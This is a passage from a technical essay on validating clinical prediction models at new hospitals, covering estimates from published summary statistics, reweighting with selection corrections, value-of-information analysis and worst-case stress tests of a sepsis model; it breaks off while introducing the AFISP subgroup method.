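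Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumours don't receive it, only 30 of them survive. Twenty more patients die, yet the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the patients with the worse predictions do even worse.

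When a model helps clinicians give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, fewer of those patients have the outcome, and the AUROC may fall. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might then switch it off even though it was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, one can interpret the direction of the change only by knowing whether the outcome is desirable and whether all patients or none previously received the treatment.

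They also argue that a model which is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it is useless for treatment decisions, because the outcomes of similar patients haven't changed. This claim is too strong if treatment has harms that the predicted outcome doesn't include. A model that spared patients an ineffective therapy would change neither the outcome it predicts nor its calibration, but the patients would avoid the side effects.

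A comparison between hospitals therefore has to account for whether clinicians at either one could see the predictions. Running the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, removes the model's effect on outcomes but not the effects of ordinary care. To find out whether using the model helps patients, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial.

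## What can be learned about a new hospital without its full patient records?

The surest way to find out how a model performs at a new hospital is to run it on that hospital's patients and compare the predictions with what happened. This requires permission to use the records, staff to extract them, and enough patients with reliable outcome data. Researchers who don't have all three may still be able to estimate the model's performance from published averages or from records without outcomes, or they can ask the hospital to run the test itself.

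### Why independent datasets are expensive

Legal agreements alone can take years. *Combining Three Cohorts of World Trade Center Rescue/Recovery Workers* describes a project that pooled three groups of workers and matched them with 13 state cancer registries. Each registry required its own data use agreement and ethics review. Completing the legal agreements took two years and seven and a half months from the start of funding.

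A study at one hospital can start sooner than a study at many, which has to wait for the slowest site. *Challenges in the Implementation of the NeoOBS Study* describes the delays in a study of sepsis in newborns at 19 sites in 11 countries. Research approvals took 3.5 months per site on average, and contracts took 4.4 months. About two-thirds of the sites opened in under seven months, but opening all of them took roughly 18 months. That study recruited new patients, so a study of existing records might need fewer approvals.

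Some of the delay in getting access to patient data is avoidable. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a shared portal in which 90% of the participating cohorts accept a standard legal agreement. The committees that control access take a median of 28 days to decide, and if the data are already in the portal, researchers can typically use them within 24 hours of completing the agreement. These are research cohorts, though, and access to hospital records would probably take longer.

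Once researchers have permission, someone must find each of the model's inputs in the new hospital's records and convert it to the format the model requires. Published costs for this step are scarce. *Machine Learning in Health Care* reports that one institution spent a total of $220,000 to develop, validate and integrate one tool that identifies patients at high risk of dialysis.

Outcomes can also take a lot of work to collect. Deaths are usually in the records already, but for other outcomes an expert has to read notes or images. Rare outcomes require many more of these labelled records. The sample-size formula for the O:E ratio gave about 3,460 patients for a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. If only 1% had it, the same precision would take about 38,000 patients, and a clinician who spent five minutes on each record would need about 3,200 hours to label them. Riley and colleagues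 point out that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable results, which is unsurprising given this workload.

### Estimates from published averages

A new hospital's average patient outcome can help indicate how well calibrated a model from elsewhere will be there. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, building models at some of six academic centres in the United States, Europe and Japan and testing them at others. The closer two centres were in their average outcome, the better calibrated a model from one tended to be at the other. The rank correlation between the difference in outcomes and the calibration error was 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

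A hospital choosing between published models could therefore start with the one from the hospital whose patient outcomes are most like its own. But part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that predicts the right average risk at one hospital will predict the wrong average at a hospital where more patients relapse. A hospital that knows its own average could also correct the model's baseline directly. The average outcome does not indicate how well the model will rank patients.

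A fuller set of averages allows an estimate of the AUROC. Medical papers usually begin with a table that describes the patients, often separately for those with and without the outcome. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, use such a table in place of the new hospital's records. An analyst who follows their method

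1. obtains the frequency of the outcome at the new hospital, and the average of each input among patients with the outcome and among those without it;
2. looks for weights that make the patients in the available dataset match all of these averages;
3. chooses, from all the sets of weights that do so, the one closest to equal weights;
4. calculates the model's AUROC, or another measure, on the weighted patients;
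5. repeats the process on resampled patients to get a confidence interval.

The third step is necessary because thousands of patients can match a few dozen averages in infinitely many ways. If "closest" means having the highest entropy (a standard measure of how evenly the weights are spread), the solution has a simple form:

$$w_i \propto e^{\nu \cdot z_i}$$

Here w is the weight of patient i, z lists the patient's values for the quantities in the table, and ν contains one number for each published average. The computer only has to find the few dozen numbers in ν, however many patients there are.

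A hospital's published averages don't show which characteristics occur together. Suppose a model gives one point for being elderly and one for having diabetes, and the new hospital reports that 60% of its patients with sepsis are elderly and 60% have diabetes, compared with 40% and 40% of its other patients. With these same averages, the model's AUROC is 0.65 if the two characteristics are independent within each group, 0.60 if the elderly patients are exactly the ones with diabetes, and 0.68 if the two overlap as little as possible. The method stays close to equal weights, so it in effect assumes that characteristics occur together at the new hospital much as they do in the available data.

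El-Hay and Yanover tested how much this matters by simulating pairs of sites with increasingly different correlations between inputs. The results are averages over 200 simulated models, with 5,000 patients in each dataset:

| Difference in correlations | AUROC at the original site | Actual AUROC at the new site | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 |
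| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 |

Assuming that the model would perform as well as before would have given an error of more than 0.11 each time, much larger than the error in even the worst estimates. But in the last row, the weights were so uneven that the estimate effectively depended on about 90 of the 5,000 patients.

In these simulations, the relation between the inputs and the outcome also changed, with one input having only a fifth of its original effect at the new site. Ordinary reweighting on the inputs can't detect such a change, but this method can detect some of it because the averages are split by outcome. If an input becomes less informative, its averages in patients with and without the outcome will be closer together.

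The method was less accurate on real data from different sources. El-Hay and Yanover used British primary care records to estimate how well three stroke risk scores would perform in other databases of women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For one score, called ATRIA, the confidence interval included the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two of the others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUROC than the British AUROC was. Primary care records often miss fatal strokes, so the researchers had counted deaths as strokes in the British data, and no set of weights can correct for a different definition of the outcome.

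### A benchmark on five US databases

*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) describes a larger test on four American insurance databases and one of electronic health records, which together contained 8.2 million records of people taking medication for major depression. The models predicted who would have a first fracture, seizure, bout of diarrhoea, episode of insomnia or gastrointestinal bleed within a year. The researchers trained models on each database, estimated their performance on the others from summary statistics, and compared the estimates with the models' actual performance.

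For most models that used age, sex and 84 items of medical history, the estimated AUROC was closer to the true value than the AUROC in the original database was. For models that used only age and sex, the estimate was sometimes further from the true value than the original AUROC. El-Hay and colleagues describe the accuracy as "good" for the larger models and "fair" for the smaller ones, but they plot the errors without listing them, so it is hard to tell what margin of error those words describe.

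They call the estimates of the Brier score excellent for both kinds of model, but the score is easy to estimate when an outcome is rare. It then depends mostly on how common the outcome is, which the summary statistics already include. In the largest insurance database, for example, only 0.4% of patients had a seizure, and a model that gave everyone a 0.4% risk would have a Brier score of about 0.004.

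Sometimes no valid weights exist. If some patients at the new hospital have a condition that nobody in the available data has, its average is above zero at that hospital but zero under any weighting of the data. One of the five databases covers retirees and contains almost nobody under 20, while 30% of the people in the Medicaid database are that young. The software checks for such problems before it calculates weights. Afterwards it compares the weighted averages with the published ones and gives no estimate if any still differ by more than a set amount. Several estimates in the benchmark are missing for this reason.

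El-Hay and Yanover's earlier version accepts an approximate match instead, balancing how accurately it reproduces the averages against how even the weights are. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the analyst sets that balance, and several answers may be equally good. Getting no answer seems more useful to a hospital, since it at least shows that the available patients are too different.

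However, getting an estimate doesn't prove that the patients are similar enough. For some pairs of databases, the method gave a poor estimate for the age and sex model and no estimate for the larger model. A table with few characteristics is easy to match, so it is less likely to reveal a mismatch.

The published averages may be imprecise, especially if they come from a small hospital. El-Hay and colleagues resample only the patients they have, so their confidence intervals don't account for error in the new hospital's averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) develops a related weighting method that does account for this error, but the method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both populations.

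El-Hay and colleagues expect that a real external validation will still be needed eventually, but they suggest using the estimates earlier to compare candidate models and drop the weak ones. The evidence supports that use, because an error of 0.04 wouldn't hide a fall from 0.85 to 0.65, though it could mislead a hospital deciding whether to buy a model.

### Records without outcomes

A hospital may be able to share its patients' characteristics before their outcomes are known. Analysts then know exactly which characteristics occur together, but not how they relate to the outcome at that hospital. They can estimate the model's average error there by reweighting the original hospital's patients to resemble the new ones. Alternatively, they can fit a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error from a patient's characteristics, and average its predictions over the new patients.

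Both need outcomes from the original hospital, some of which may be missing for non-random reasons. For example, a high troponin level, a sign of heart muscle damage, appears in the records only if a clinician ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines a correction for this selection with the correction for differences between the hospitals' patients.

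The original age example shows why both are necessary. The model errs on 20% of elderly patients and 5% of everyone else, and its true error is 14% at hospital B, which has twice A's share of elderly patients (60% against 30%). Now suppose that A's clinicians order the test that establishes the outcome for only 25% of elderly patients but for 75% of the others. An analyst with A's tested patients and B's ages could get any of these answers:

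| What the analyst corrects for | Estimated error at B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% |
| Who had the test at A | 9.5% |
| B's larger share of elderly patients | 10.0% |
| Both | 14.0% |

To correct for both, the analyst gives each tested elderly patient a weight of 2 because they are twice as common at B, and multiplies it by 4 because only one in four had the test. In general, the error in the target population, ψ, is

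$$\psi = E_T[\mu(X)] = E_S\left[\frac{w(X)\,D\,L}{\pi(X)}\right]$$

L is the model's error on a patient, and μ(X) is its expected error on patients with characteristics X. D is 1 if the original hospital established the patient's outcome and 0 if it didn't, and π(X) is the probability that it did. The weight w(X) is the frequency of patients with characteristics X at the new hospital (T) divided by their frequency at the original one (S). The middle expression corresponds to the second model, and the right expression corresponds to reweighting.

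Ulichney and Coston's estimator uses both the weights and the second model. It averages the second model's predictions over the new patients, then adds a weighted average of that model's errors on patients with known outcomes. A small flaw in either the weights or the second model has little effect on the estimate if the other is accurate. The method works for any performance measure that is an average over patients. The AUROC instead compares pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, so an analyst would have to weight each pair by the product of the two patients' weights.

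They tested the estimator on intensive care patients from the eICU database. They built a model at a hospital whose patients were typical of the database in age and ethnicity, then estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African Americans, one had more white patients, and one had older patients. In the first test, they used real patients but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the model's true error. They also made outcomes more likely to be missing for older patients, who had the highest risk.

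The combined estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Its typical total error, which includes random variation as well as bias, was also among the lowest. However, two simpler methods sometimes matched it. Correcting only for differences in patients did as well at the hospital with younger patients, and correcting only for selection did about as well at the hospital with more white patients. The results at the third hospital were too uncertain to show which method was best.

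The second test used real laboratory results, including troponin and BNP, a marker of strain on the heart. At two of the three new hospitals, the combined estimate of the model's error for BNP was well above the error at the original hospital. For troponin, the estimates differed less between hospitals. The untested patients' results are unknown, so this test shows that the choice of method matters in practice but can't show which estimate is right.

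The correction for selection assumes that clinicians decide whether to test based only on characteristics in the analyst's data. In the test on real data, these were the patient's demographics, the type of intensive care unit and details of the admission. A doctor who orders a troponin test has probably also noticed something these data don't include. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and the outcome, every estimator became biased, and the bias grew as the factor became stronger.

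The same happened when they changed the relation between characteristics and outcome at the new hospital. No improvement to the estimator can fix this. Imagine two new hospitals with identical patient records, but elderly patients at one are frailer in a way nobody records. Without outcomes, an analyst has the same data from both and must give the same estimate for both, so at least one estimate will be wrong. Data from more patients would make the wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it.

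*Machine Learning in Health Care* cites a model for *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection common in hospitals, that researchers tested at two academic medical centres. Some of the top risk factors at one centre were protective at the other. A short table of averages split by outcome would probably have revealed this reversal, but complete records without outcomes would not have. If a hospital can share only a little information, a few facts about outcomes may therefore be more useful than extensive patient data without them.

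### Sending the model to the hospital

If a hospital has both records and outcomes but can't share them, its staff can run the model on their own computers and send back only the results. This is called federated evaluation. MedPerf, an open platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, distributes the model with the code for preparing data and scoring predictions, so every hospital runs the same test.

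Unlike the methods above, testing the model within the hospital measures its actual performance there, including the effects of any change in the relation between inputs and outcome. It also avoids transferring patient records, which should make the legal agreements simpler. But the hospital still has to find the model's inputs in its records, establish outcomes, have enough patients, and provide the staff.

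Validating a model at another hospital can take a lot of work when the two hospitals can't see each other's patient data. In *Machine Learning Predicts Cerebral Vasospasm in Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Patients*, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to validate their models for patients with bleeding around the brain at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Both institutions used record software from the same company, but matching up the inputs still took a long time, mainly because neither team could look at the other's records. Clinicians at Vanderbilt had to check the matches, and a researcher there with programming experience had to train and test the model. The process was so complicated that the team tried only one version of the model.

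Keeping the data private also makes a bad result harder to explain. If a model does poorly because somebody matched the wrong laboratory test to one of its inputs, the developers see only a low AUROC. They could also ask for the average of each input, which would reveal an error such as a wrong unit, but they still couldn't examine the patients the model got wrong.

Hospitals that convert their records to a shared data format can reuse that work across many tests. The owners of the five databases in El-Hay and colleagues' benchmark had already converted them to a common format called OMOP, so researchers could run the same analysis on each. With a shared format, testing the first model at a hospital takes much more work than testing later models that use the same inputs.

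### Is another dataset worth the cost?

More data are valuable only if they might change a decision. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, measure this value in terms of net benefit (true alarms minus weighted false ones). Clinicians can use the model to decide whom to treat, treat everybody, or treat nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. A small validation study may lead them to choose the wrong option. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average net benefit they would gain by knowing for certain which option is best:

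$$\mathrm{EVPI} = E[\max(0, NB_{model}, NB_{all})] - \max(0, E[NB_{model}], E[NB_{all}])$$

The first term is the average result if clinicians could learn the true net benefits before choosing. The second is the result of choosing the option that looks best now.

One study tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 17,796 patients from outside the United States in the GUSTO trial. To imitate a typical small validation, the test used 500 of the trial's American patients, 43 of whom died. The study assumed that doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 2% more aggressively. That threshold implies that finding one patient who would otherwise die justifies 49 unnecessary treatments.

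Using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, slightly higher than the 0.0672 from treating everyone. The researchers resampled the 500 patients 10,000 times to see how much chance could have affected this result. The model was the best choice in 76% of the samples, and treating everyone was better in the other 24%. In one sample, treating everyone had a net benefit of 0.1010 and the model 0.0936, so a doctor who used the model would lose 0.0074 in net benefit. The average loss over all the samples, including those with no loss, was 0.0005.

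This is tiny for each decision, but the United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year. If a national guideline recommended the model on this evidence, the expected loss each year would be equivalent to missing 400 patients who will die within 30 days, or to giving 19,600 unnecessary treatments. This is an average over what might be true. Most likely the model is the best choice and nothing is lost, but there is a one in four chance of a larger loss.

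The value of a validation study depends heavily on who is deciding whether to run it. A hospital that treats 500 heart attacks a year would gain the equivalent of one extra patient correctly identified every four years. Few hospitals would pay for a study for that benefit, even though it would be worthwhile for the country.

Perfect information would require an infinite number of patients. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues extend the method to studies of a given size. They simulate the results that a new study might produce, work out which option clinicians would choose after each, and average the gain. In the same heart attack example, data from 1,000 more patients would be worth 806 correctly identified patients a year, about 80% of the maximum possible gain. Going beyond 4,000 patients would add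 little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, further data would have no value, because data from the first 500 patients had already settled the decision.

The maximum in this second analysis is 1,004 patients a year, two and a half times the earlier figure of 400. The difference seems to come from a small change in the assumptions. The second analysis starts from a "flat prior", which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary patients to the data, including one death that the model missed. Because the model had missed only two of the 43 real deaths, adding a third cuts its expected advantage over treating everyone from 0.0020 to about 0.0002. The two options are then almost equal, which makes further data more valuable. With so few deaths, either figure is only a rough guide to how much a new study is worth.

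The result is also measured in patients rather than money, so a hospital can't compare it directly with the cost of legal agreements and staff. And the method needs some initial information about the model's performance in the target population. This can come from a pilot study, but Sadatsafavi and colleagues also allow expert opinion, or results from elsewhere with extra uncertainty added. An estimate from published averages could work too. Their calculations treat the target as a single uniform population, so they can't yet help researchers decide whether the next 1,000 patients should come from one hospital or from ten.

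## How can one hospital's data and expert causal knowledge stand in for new datasets?

Published averages, records without outcomes and federated evaluation all rely on data from the new hospital, so a developer can't use them before knowing which hospitals will use the model. In 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a stress test for this situation. It needs only the finished model, test data from one hospital, and an expert's judgement about what might differ at other hospitals.

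The test relies on variation within the hospital. Even clinicians who order lactate only for patients who worry them will leave some patients with sepsis untested and test some without it. A hospital with different testing habits would have different proportions of tested and untested patients with and without sepsis. An analyst can imitate such a hospital by selecting a subset of the existing records, and can search for the subset on which the model performs worst.

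### Mutable and immutable variables

The expert sorts the model's inputs and the outcome into three sets. The immutable variables, Z, keep the distribution they have in the data. The mutable variables, W, may become more or less common among patients with the same Z. The remaining variables, V, depend on W and Z exactly as before. The joint distribution then has three factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(V|W,Z)\,P(W|Z)\,P(Z)$$

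Suppose Z is the patient's age and condition, W is whether a clinician ordered a lactate test, and V is the test result. Then P(Z) describes the patients, P(W|Z) describes ordering habits, and P(V|W,Z) describes how lactate responds to disease. Of these three distributions, only P(W|Z) may change.

The choice of which variables are mutable determines what kind of shift the test measures. If every input is mutable, the test measures how the model would perform under covariate shift, meaning on a different mix of patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared this version with one in which only test orders could change, using a real diagnostic model. When all the inputs could change, the 60% of patients on whom the model performed worst had a very different age distribution from the hospital's. When only test orders could change, the age distribution stayed the same. A hospital with similar patients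 but different ordering habits needs the second version.

### What causal knowledge supplies

An expert has to know which mechanism can differ between hospitals. A causal graph shows this as an arrow from "hospital" to the affected variable. One hospital's data can't reveal it, because "hospital" has the same value in every record. But a clinician who has worked in several emergency departments may well know that lactate ordering varies between them.

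The expert also has to know what belongs in Z, because a change in P(W|Z) represents a change of practice only if Z accounts for the reasons tested and untested patients differ. Suppose half of the patients with sepsis have a mild form, and clinicians test 96% of the severe cases but only 64% of the mild ones. Overall, 80% of patients with sepsis get a test, and 90% of the untested patients have the mild form. If Z includes sepsis but not its severity, a subsample with more untested patients will also have more mild cases. The model may miss these patients because mild sepsis is hard to recognise, whether or not anyone orders a test. The analyst would then blame ordering habits for errors caused by a different mix of patients.

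Subbaswamy and colleagues prove a rule for choosing Z when the graph is right and the records contain all common causes. If Z contains every variable that W doesn't influence, directly or indirectly, changing P(W|Z) is equivalent to changing how clinicians make the decision. Z must exclude variables that W does influence. For example, a lactate result exists only if somebody ordered the test, so an analyst who held the result fixed couldn't vary the order.

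Extra variables in Z do no harm if they come before the decision, but they leave less variation in that decision among patients with the same Z values. If clinicians always test patients with a fever above 39°C and Z includes temperature, the data contain no untested patients with such a fever, so the stress test can't show how the model would perform on them.

Hidden common causes make the choice of Z harder. Subbaswamy and colleagues' second rule, for this case, says that Z must also include any recorded variables that share a hidden cause with W, and the causes of those variables. But Z can't include an impression that a clinician never wrote down.

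Records also depend on who comes to the hospital. In the meningitis example, Subbaswamy and Saria imagine a local clinic that looks after people on beta blockers, so the hospital rarely sees these people unless they have meningitis. If the share of patients on beta blockers differed at another hospital, the reason could be who attends rather than how doctors prescribe.

### The worst-case subsample

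Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients are sick, and that clinicians order a test for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The model's error rate depends on whether the patient is sick and whether the patient had the test. Sickness is immutable and testing is mutable. For 1,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Error rate | Expected errors | Number in the worst half | Expected errors there |
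|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 80 | 10% | 8 | 30 | 3 |
| Sick, untested | 20 | 60% | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 20% | 18 | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy, untested | 810 | 2% | 16.2 | 360 | 7.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.4% | 54.2 | 500 | 40.2 |

The average error is 5.4%. To find the worst half, the analyst must choose 50 of the 100 sick patients and 450 of the 900 healthy ones, so that 10% are still sick. Among the sick, the untested have the higher error rate, so the analyst chooses all 20 of them and 30 tested patients. Among the healthy, the analyst chooses all 90 tested patients and 360 untested ones. The error in this half is 40.2/500, or 8.0%, and the ordering rate rises from 17% to 24%.

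Without the constraint on sickness, the worst half would have an error of 8.8%, but it would contain all 100 sick patients, doubling the share of sick patients to 20%. The error would then no longer reflect a change in testing alone.

Smaller subsamples allow larger changes in practice:

| Size of subsample | Share of the sick tested | Share of the healthy tested | Overall ordering rate | Error |
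|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 24% | 8.0% |
| 25% | 20% | 40% | 38% | 13.3% |

A subsample of half the patients can at most double how often clinicians make a given decision for a given kind of patient, and a subsample of a quarter can at most quadruple it. The robustness set is the collection of all distributions within such a limit. It can include absurd practices, such as the one in the last row, where clinicians test healthy patients twice as often as sick ones. A low worst-case result therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a danger that any hospital faces, so the choice of subsample size needs to be justified.

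Formally, let α be the size of the subsample as a share of the data (the 2021 paper writes this as 1 − α). Let μ(W,Z) be the model's expected loss on patients with given values of W and Z, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is

$$R_\alpha = \max_h \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[h(W,Z)|Z] = \alpha$$

The function h gives the share of each kind of patient that enters the subsample. In the example, it is 1 for untested sick patients and 30/80 for tested sick patients. The constraint keeps the distribution of Z the same. Because h can depend only on W and Z, the analyst can't just collect the patients the model got wrong. With about 54 errors per 1,000 patients, a 5% subsample chosen that way would have a 100% error rate and reveal nothing about testing.

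### Estimating the worst case

The maximum has a simpler form. Within each group of patients with the same Z, the worst subsample consists of those whose expected loss is above some threshold η(Z). For a half-size subsample, the threshold is the group's median expected loss. In general it is the quantile that leaves a share α above it, and the worst-case risk is

$$R_\alpha = E\left[\eta(Z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\ \mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z))\right]$$

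In the example, the median expected loss is 10% for the sick and 2% for the healthy. One in five of the sick has an expected loss 50 percentage points above the median, so the formula gives 10% + 2 × 20% × 50%, or 30%, for the sick. The same calculation gives 5.6% for the healthy, and the weighted average is 8.0%, as before.

With real records, an analyst can't read μ and η off a table, because few patients share exactly the same age and history. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate both by machine learning:

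1. Divide the test patients into several groups, or folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a model that predicts the clinical model's loss from W and Z. This gives an estimate of μ.
3. On the same folds, fit a quantile regression that predicts the threshold η from Z.
4. Apply both to the patients in the fold set aside, and select those whose predicted loss is above their threshold.
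5. Calculate the worst-case risk in that fold, with a correction for errors in the predicted losses.
6. Repeat for every fold and average the results.

A "plug-in" estimate, which puts the predicted losses straight into the formula, is biased. Flexible machine-learning methods pull extreme predictions toward the average to avoid overfitting, and the worst case depends on those extremes. For example, if the method predicts a 40% loss for untested sick patients when the true loss is 60%, the plug-in estimate for the worst half is 7.2% instead of 8.0%. More data reduces this bias only slowly, so an ordinary confidence interval could be narrow and still miss the true value.

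The correction compares predicted losses with actual ones among the selected patients:

$$\hat R_\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\ \hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i) + \frac{\hat h_i}{\alpha}(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the actual loss on patient i, and ĥ is 1 if the patient is in the subsample and 0 otherwise. In the example, the method predicts eight errors among the 20 untested sick patients, but 12 occur. The four extra errors among 500 patients add 0.8 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 8.0%.

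If the patients selected using the fitted models make up exactly the share α of every group, the formula reduces to those patients' average actual loss. If the wrong patients are selected, the correction can't identify the right ones, and the estimate will tend to be too optimistic.

Setting a fold aside (cross-fitting) prevents the opposite bias. If the loss model were fitted using a patient's own error, the method would tend to select patients on whom the clinical model had failed by chance, and the worst case would look worse than it is.

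Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of patients, even if the fitted models improve more slowly. With eight times as many patients, an error that shrinks at this rate falls to about 35% of its original size, while one that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3) falls only to 50%. The confidence intervals are valid only if the fitted models' error shrinks slightly faster than N^(−1/3).

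Yes-or-no variables such as test orders need one more step, because they can give many patients the same expected loss. In the example, 80 tested sick patients tie at 10%, but only 30 of them fit in the worst half. The method breaks ties by adding a tiny random amount to each predicted loss, which changes the worst-case risk by at most that amount.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, dispute the proof, arguing that the 2021 method doesn't properly correct for errors in the estimated threshold. Their estimator recalculates the threshold on the patients set aside, but it has no immutable variables, so it can't isolate a change in practice.

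The practical difference may be small when expected losses vary smoothly, because the true threshold minimises the formula, so a small error in the threshold barely changes the formula's value. But test orders create many ties, so the objection may matter more for a study of test ordering. If Li and colleagues are right, the 2021 confidence intervals are less reliable than they look.

### The test on two hospitals

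Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a sepsis model trained with records from Hospital A, whose emergency department supplied 278,947 patient encounters over four years. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of them. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used vital signs, laboratory tests, age and sex. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for the stress test. They treated test ordering as mutable and sepsis status, age and sex as immutable.

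Hospital B belonged to the same network and supplied 96,574 encounters. Its patients were very similar in age to those at A, 39% were female compared with 42% at A, and 2.8% had sepsis. Clinicians ordered white blood cell counts about equally often at the two hospitals, but they ordered lactate tests for 23% of patients at B and 11% at A.

Using A's data alone, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy (the share of patients it classified correctly) on worst-case subsamples of every size. As the subsamples shrank, accuracy fell and the ordering rate rose. At a size of 0.39 the ordering rate reached 23%, the same as at B, so the researchers expected the model's accuracy at B to be no lower than the estimate for that subsample. When they ran the model at B, its accuracy was lower than at A and roughly equal to the estimate, well inside the 95% confidence interval.

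They also compared the model with one trained to be stable under changes in test ordering. They weighted each training patient by the inverse of the estimated probability of the ordering decision that patient received, given sepsis status, age and sex. This made test orders nearly random with respect to those variables, so the model was less likely to learn to rely on the orders. On their respective worst-case subsamples, the stable model was more accurate than the ordinary one, and the gap grew as the subsamples got smaller. The difference was statistically significant only for subsamples of 10% or less. The comparison did not test whether such training helps at real hospitals.

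Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared the ordinary model with qSOFA, a bedside score that clinicians calculate from breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA on worst-case subsamples of every size, which they treat as evidence that it is safe relative to usual care under many ordering patterns.

They then looked at what the worst-case subsamples had in common. The correlation between having sepsis and having the test was weaker in smaller subsamples. They concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. This finding is more useful to a buyer than the worst-case number alone, because a hospital can easily find out whether it tests everybody.

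### How much the agreement at Hospital B proves

The match at B is encouraging, but it is a single result from two hospitals in the same network. They probably share many practices and systems that differ between unrelated hospitals. A hospital with different laboratory equipment, another definition of sepsis or different patients would have been a harder test.

The estimate is a floor on accuracy for any hospital whose practice lies within the robustness set, so a much higher accuracy at B would have been just as consistent with it. The close match between B's accuracy and the estimate could mean that B orders lactate in nearly the least favourable way possible for its ordering rate, or that something else lowered accuracy. For example, sepsis was a third more common at B, while the stress test held its frequency at A's level.

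The researchers needed B's ordering rate to choose the size of 0.39. One percentage is far easier to obtain than thousands of records with outcomes, so the method would still save a lot of work if a hospital could supply its rate. But a developer with no particular hospital in mind would have to guess the size, and the experiment doesn't test how accurate such guesses would be.

Accuracy is a poor measure when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis. A rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be right for 97.9% of A's patients. It would also look perfectly robust, because every worst-case subsample has the same proportion of sepsis cases and so would give the same accuracy. A model could therefore pass this test while missing nearly every case. The comparison with qSOFA has the same weakness, since a score that raises more false alarms loses accuracy even if it finds more sepsis. Sensitivity, calibration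 or net benefit would have been more informative.

The choice of immutable variables is questionable too. In the experiment's causal graph, lactate test ordering depends only on sepsis status, age and sex, but clinicians also see the patient's vital signs. Two patients with sepsis, one with a high fever and one without, may have very different chances of getting the test. The worst-case subsamples could therefore have more patients with misleading vital signs, as well as different test ordering. If Z had included the vital signs recorded before the order, the interpretation would have been safer.

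Finally, the dataset may contain the information leak that Lasko and colleagues warn about, because the researchers used records up to the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it and up to discharge for everyone else. If they prepared B's data the same way, the agreement between the hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What one dataset cannot show

Like reweighting, a stress test needs overlap, so it can't show how the model handles kinds of patients or events that Hospital A never had. The data also can't show what would happen if P(V|W,Z) changed, as it would if another hospital's laboratory reported lactate in different units. An expert could make the laboratory results mutable, but the method could still select only from A's measurements.

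Small subsamples need large datasets. The 10,000 evaluation patients included about 210 with sepsis, so a 10% subsample would contain only about 21 of them, and a few unlucky errors could change the result noticeably. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that small subsamples can make the worst case look better than it is, because the loss model tends to smooth over rare kinds of patients on whom the clinical model does very badly.

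Because the method averages a loss over patients, it also can't search directly for the subsample with the lowest AUROC.

A low worst-case result may not mean the model is flawed. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients, which makes the "worst case" hard to define. If untested patients are hard for any model to diagnose, every model will score poorly on a subsample full of them. Comparing two models on the same subsample, as in the comparison with qSOFA, partly avoids this problem.

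### From worst-case subsamples to named subgroups

A worst-case subsample is a mixture of patients, and a hospital can't easily tell whether it treats many similar patients. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes AFISP, a method that turns the mixture into a list of recognisable subgroups. AFISP has no immutable variables because it is meant to find patients on whom a model does badly rather than isolate a change in practice.

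The researchers built a model that predicts which patients on an ordinary ward will deteriorate, using data from one of five Johns Hopkins hospitals. They evaluated it on 60,998 encounters from all five. An analyst who uses AFISP

1. chooses the features that may define a subgroup, here 91 of them, including illnesses, age, sex and how the patient was admitted;
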